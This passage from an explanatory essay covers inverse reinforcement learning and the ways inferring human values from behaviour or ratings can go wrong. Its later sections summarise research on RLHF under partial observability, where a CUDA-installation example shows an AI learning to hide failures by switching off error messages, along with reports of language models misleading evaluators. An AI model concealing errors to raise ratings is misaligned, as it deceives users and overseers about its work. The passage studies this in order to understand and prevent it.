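where Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and chooses optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β measures how reliably she picks better options. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always picks the best.

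With two options, the odds of choosing a over b are e^(β(Q(a) − Q(b))). Suppose Ines walks home through the park on 80 days out of 100 and along the main road on the other 20. The odds are 4 to 1, so the park is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more to her than the road if β is 1. If β is 2, the difference is 0.69, but the park is still worth more to her.

The formula doesn't explain why Ines sometimes takes the road. She may be making mistakes, but economists usually assume that she always takes the better route and has reasons the observer can't see, such as a heavy bag. The probabilities are the same either way, but a machine that kept her off the road would be correcting a mistake in the first case and acting against her wishes in the second.

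### The wrong domain

Suppose Ines has a dying friend and takes the option from the two-pill case that saves him but leaves her convinced that he died. An observer who assumes that her utility depends only on her percepts must conclude that she wanted to believe her friend was dead rather than alive.

He may resist this conclusion at first. Say he gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that seeing her friend alive is worth 2 units more to Ines than believing him dead, and 1% to the reverse. If β is 1, she would take pill A with probability 0.12 under the first hypothesis and 0.88 under the second. Her choice of pill A multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by e² ≈ 7.4, raising its probability from 1% to about 7%. If she does the same for two more friends, it rises to 80%. More evidence makes him more confident in a false hypothesis because he never considered that she might want her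 friends to live.

A machine that acted on his conclusion would try to convince Ines that her friends had died. It would have no reason to cure them, since it could convince her with a forged letter.

The observer could discover his error by offering Ines a choice between pill A and doing nothing, since both leave her believing that her friend is dead. If only those later beliefs count, as his model assumes, the two options have equal value and she should take pill A half the time, whatever β is. Under his model, the chance that she takes it ten times out of ten is 1 in 1,024. But if she does, he will notice his error only if he checks how well his best hypothesis fits her choices, not just which hypothesis fits best.

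Giving Ines a world-based utility function solves this problem but makes her beliefs about the world matter more. If she takes pill B, she may want the pleasant illusion, or she may have mistaken the pill for the cure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, just as it only partly reveals the reward.

The observer may also know less than the person who made the decision. A doctor might withhold a drug because the patient looks frail, while the medical record contains only test results that favour treatment. Anyone who infers her values from the record could conclude that she cares little about curing people. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make an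 expert's choices look optimal. A small change suggests that missing information could explain a strange choice, but it doesn't prove that the doctor saw something the record left out.

### The wrong choice rule

Even with the right domain, an observer can mistake errors for preferences. Suppose Ines plays chess and falls into the same trap in nine games out of ten, losing her queen each time. The Boltzmann formula implies that she values falling into the trap more than avoiding it, by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 if β is 1. The formula allows only for mistakes that become rarer as their consequences get worse, not for one she makes regularly because she doesn't see the trap. The distorted probabilities of prospect theory would mislead an observer in a similar way.

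*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) examines this problem in a driving task. The true reward penalises hitting cones and parked cars, and the driver has limited attention. The comparison is a standard model in which the driver notices everything, but the reward may include an invented bonus for driving over patches of ice. Such a bonus might reproduce the driver's behaviour quite well. But if she drove over the ice because she was watching the cones, she would not want a car that steered towards it.

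People's choices also change as they learn. A newcomer to a city may eat at several bad restaurants before she finds a good one, so her early choices are weak evidence of her taste in food. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human errors assumed that a person's policy stays fixed, and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning.

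### Values and mistakes that fit the same behaviour

The observer might try to infer Ines's choice rule along with her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both. They call the choice rule a *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy.

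So Ines may hate losing her queen and be bad at chess, or love losing it and be good at getting what she wants. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the theorem assumes the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward function by its Kolmogorov complexity, as AIXI's prior does for environments. They found three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair can be.

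| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces her actual behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |

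A reward function that fits all of Ines's moves is at most slightly more complex than the right explanation, in which she wants to win but overlooks certain traps. Instead of listing her moves, a program can use the right explanation to work out what she will do, then assign a reward of 1 to doing it. If the right explanation takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 200, the second pair in the table needs at most 1,000,200 bits. It could need far fewer if some shorter program predicts her behaviour without separating her values from her mistakes.

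Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the right pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the exact strength of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do over the Allais choices, so any division into values and mistakes contains extra information about whoever made it.

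They proved that reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a pair of similar complexity that fits the behaviour equally well. If Ines wants to win but plays imperfectly, then under the reversed pair she wants to lose but is bad at losing. The proof assumes a programming language in which such reversals are short to write.

"Similar complexity" is a weaker result than it sounds, because under a prior like AIXI's, a reversal that took ten more bits would make the reversed pair about a thousand times less probable. The case against relying on simplicity therefore depends mainly on the unproved claim that the right pair is much longer than the absurd ones. I find that claim plausible, because a program can predict what people do without specifying which of their actions are mistakes.

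Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about values or rationality that can't be learned from observation. For example, an observer might assume that a chess player who groans when she loses her queen didn't want to lose it. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they presumably share many such assumptions. The Boltzmann formula is also a normative assumption, although few of its users would describe it that way.

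### Which errors are harmless

Every model of human choice is wrong somewhere, so it helps to know which errors spoil the inference. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who uses the Boltzmann formula with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, as in the example of the park. He can't count on the full ranking if the choice rule is wrong in any other way. If he only needs to identify the best policies, the formula still works as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Ines's regular blunder at chess violates even this condition. If the observer instead assumes that people always choose optimally, any error in the choice rule can spoil the inference.

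*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, for all of the usual models, even a tiny error in the discount rate can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

Suppose Ines is indifferent about visiting a gym and multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay. An observer who thinks she multiplies them by 0.89 could infer that arriving is worth 890 to her and leaving, one step later, is worth −1,000. With his discount factor, the visit is worth 890 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, which fits her indifference. With her real one, it would be worth 890 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −10, so someone with those rewards would avoid the gym. Multiplying both rewards by a hundred fits her behaviour just as well and makes the error a hundred times larger.

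A sensible observer would probably reject enormous rewards that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of these errors, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. They found the same sensitivity to small errors in assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes.

They also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This is less worrying than it sounds, because their measure of error doesn't account for how strong preferences are. If Ines chose tea over coffee 51% of the time and the observer recorded 49%, he would get her preference backwards, and the measure would count this as a complete reversal even though Ines hardly minds which she drinks.

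*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward inferred under a wrong choice model is still well defined but may not be the agent's own, so an observer can get a precise answer with no sign that it is wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts whose behaviour fits the assumed model for a reward function close to their real one. In new environments, the inferred reward then works about as well as the expert's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error from limited data. This result covers a person who is slightly mistaken about her goal, but not one whose mistakes make her seem to want something quite different.

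### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers of language models often ask people to judge the AI's work instead of watching them make choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a simple version, a rater picks the better of two pieces of work, a program infers a reward function from many such picks, and the developers train the AI to get a high inferred reward.

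Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, asked what happens when the rater sees only part of what the AI did. In their model, the rater cares about the whole course of events s, whose true value to her is G(s), but she sees only observations o. She forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and values the work at

Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

She then uses these estimates instead of the true values to choose between two pieces of work, following the Boltzmann formula. The standard method assumes she saw everything, so it treats her estimates as the values of the events themselves.

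One of their examples is an AI that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to her. It can then stop, or try to install a package called CUDA, which is worth another 10 if it works and −5 if it fails. The AI can also run the installation with error messages switched off. Hiding a failure subtracts a further 1, because she would rather know about it.

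The rater sees only a log. If it shows only the driver, the AI may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If she thinks these are equally likely, she values that log at −2. A log that shows a failure is worth −4. The averages below assume that the installation succeeds half the time.

| What the AI does | True average value | Average value in the rater's eyes |
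|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and reports errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |

Training on her feedback therefore produces an AI that hides errors, although she would rather it reported them. This happens whenever she thinks a short log has less than a 5/6 chance of hiding a failure. If she knew that the AI always hid its errors, she would treat every short log as a failure worth −5, and her estimate of the average would fall to the true value of 3. The feedback goes wrong because her belief stays the same while training changes the AI's behaviour.

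A perception-based utility function describes her ratings exactly, since they depend only on the log, but it misdescribes her values, because she cares about the state of her computer. Ines could give equally misleading ratings. When she chooses between the pills, she knows what each will do and picks pill A. If someone asked her a year later how things had turned out, she would give a low rating after pill A and a high one after pill B. Her choice shows that she cares about her friend, but anyone judged by her later ratings would score higher by deceiving her about him.

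A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the AI ought to stop after the driver. If the rater is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure, she values it at −4.4. Trying and reporting any errors is worth more, 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, so the AI learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to avoid looking dishonest. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, and they call making work look better than it is *deceptive inflation*. They proved that if each course of events always produces the same observations, whenever this kind of training replaces a truly best policy with a worse one, the new policy has at least one of these faults.

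The example is artificial, and real raters don't calculate expected values. Lang and colleagues therefore consider their model optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. They also cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead evaluators who had a partial view or too little time.

### Correcting for biases and beliefs

One remedy is to learn people's biases before inferring their values. Researchers could watch Ines solve chess puzzles, where they know she is trying to win, find out which traps she overlooks, and use this to interpret her other games. The theorem about planners doesn't apply to the puzzles because the researchers supply her goal themselves. But they must also assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes when they don't know her goal. This method would be harder to use for a choice of career, where nobody can give her the goal in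 advance. Asking her about her own mistakes would help, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their values can change with the order of the questions.

Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters believe when those raters have a limited view. The standard method failed in four small simulations, and a method given the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of them. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback hadn't fully determined the rater's values.

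A successful installation of CUDA produces the same log whether or not the AI had switched off error messages. From the rater's feedback, developers can infer only the average value she places on these two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely and values both at 11, her feedback would be the same as if she valued success with error messages on at 1 and success with them off at 21. An AI trained on the second pair of values would hide its errors, even if the developers had modelled her beliefs perfectly.

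Lang and colleagues proved that, without this ambiguity, small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in her inferred values. That is more encouraging than the results on discount rates, but someone still has to find out what she believes. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling a rater's expectations about the features that matter to her.

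*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a simpler precaution for cases where the program that infers the reward can interpret the observations no better than the rater can. During training, developers give the program only the observations the rater saw, so it can't learn to associate her approval with errors that were hidden from her. In theory, the program could later evaluate complete records of the AI's work, including the errors, but training on partial records doesn't guarantee that it will apply what it learned correctly to complete ones.

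Developers could also ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) proposes feedback in hindsight, because people are less uncertain about outcomes they have experienced than about future ones. A user who has tried to run a program that needs CUDA will know whether the installation worked, regardless of what was in the log. This helps only if the rater eventually learns the truth. After pill B, Ines never would, so she would keep giving a high rating for the rest of her life.
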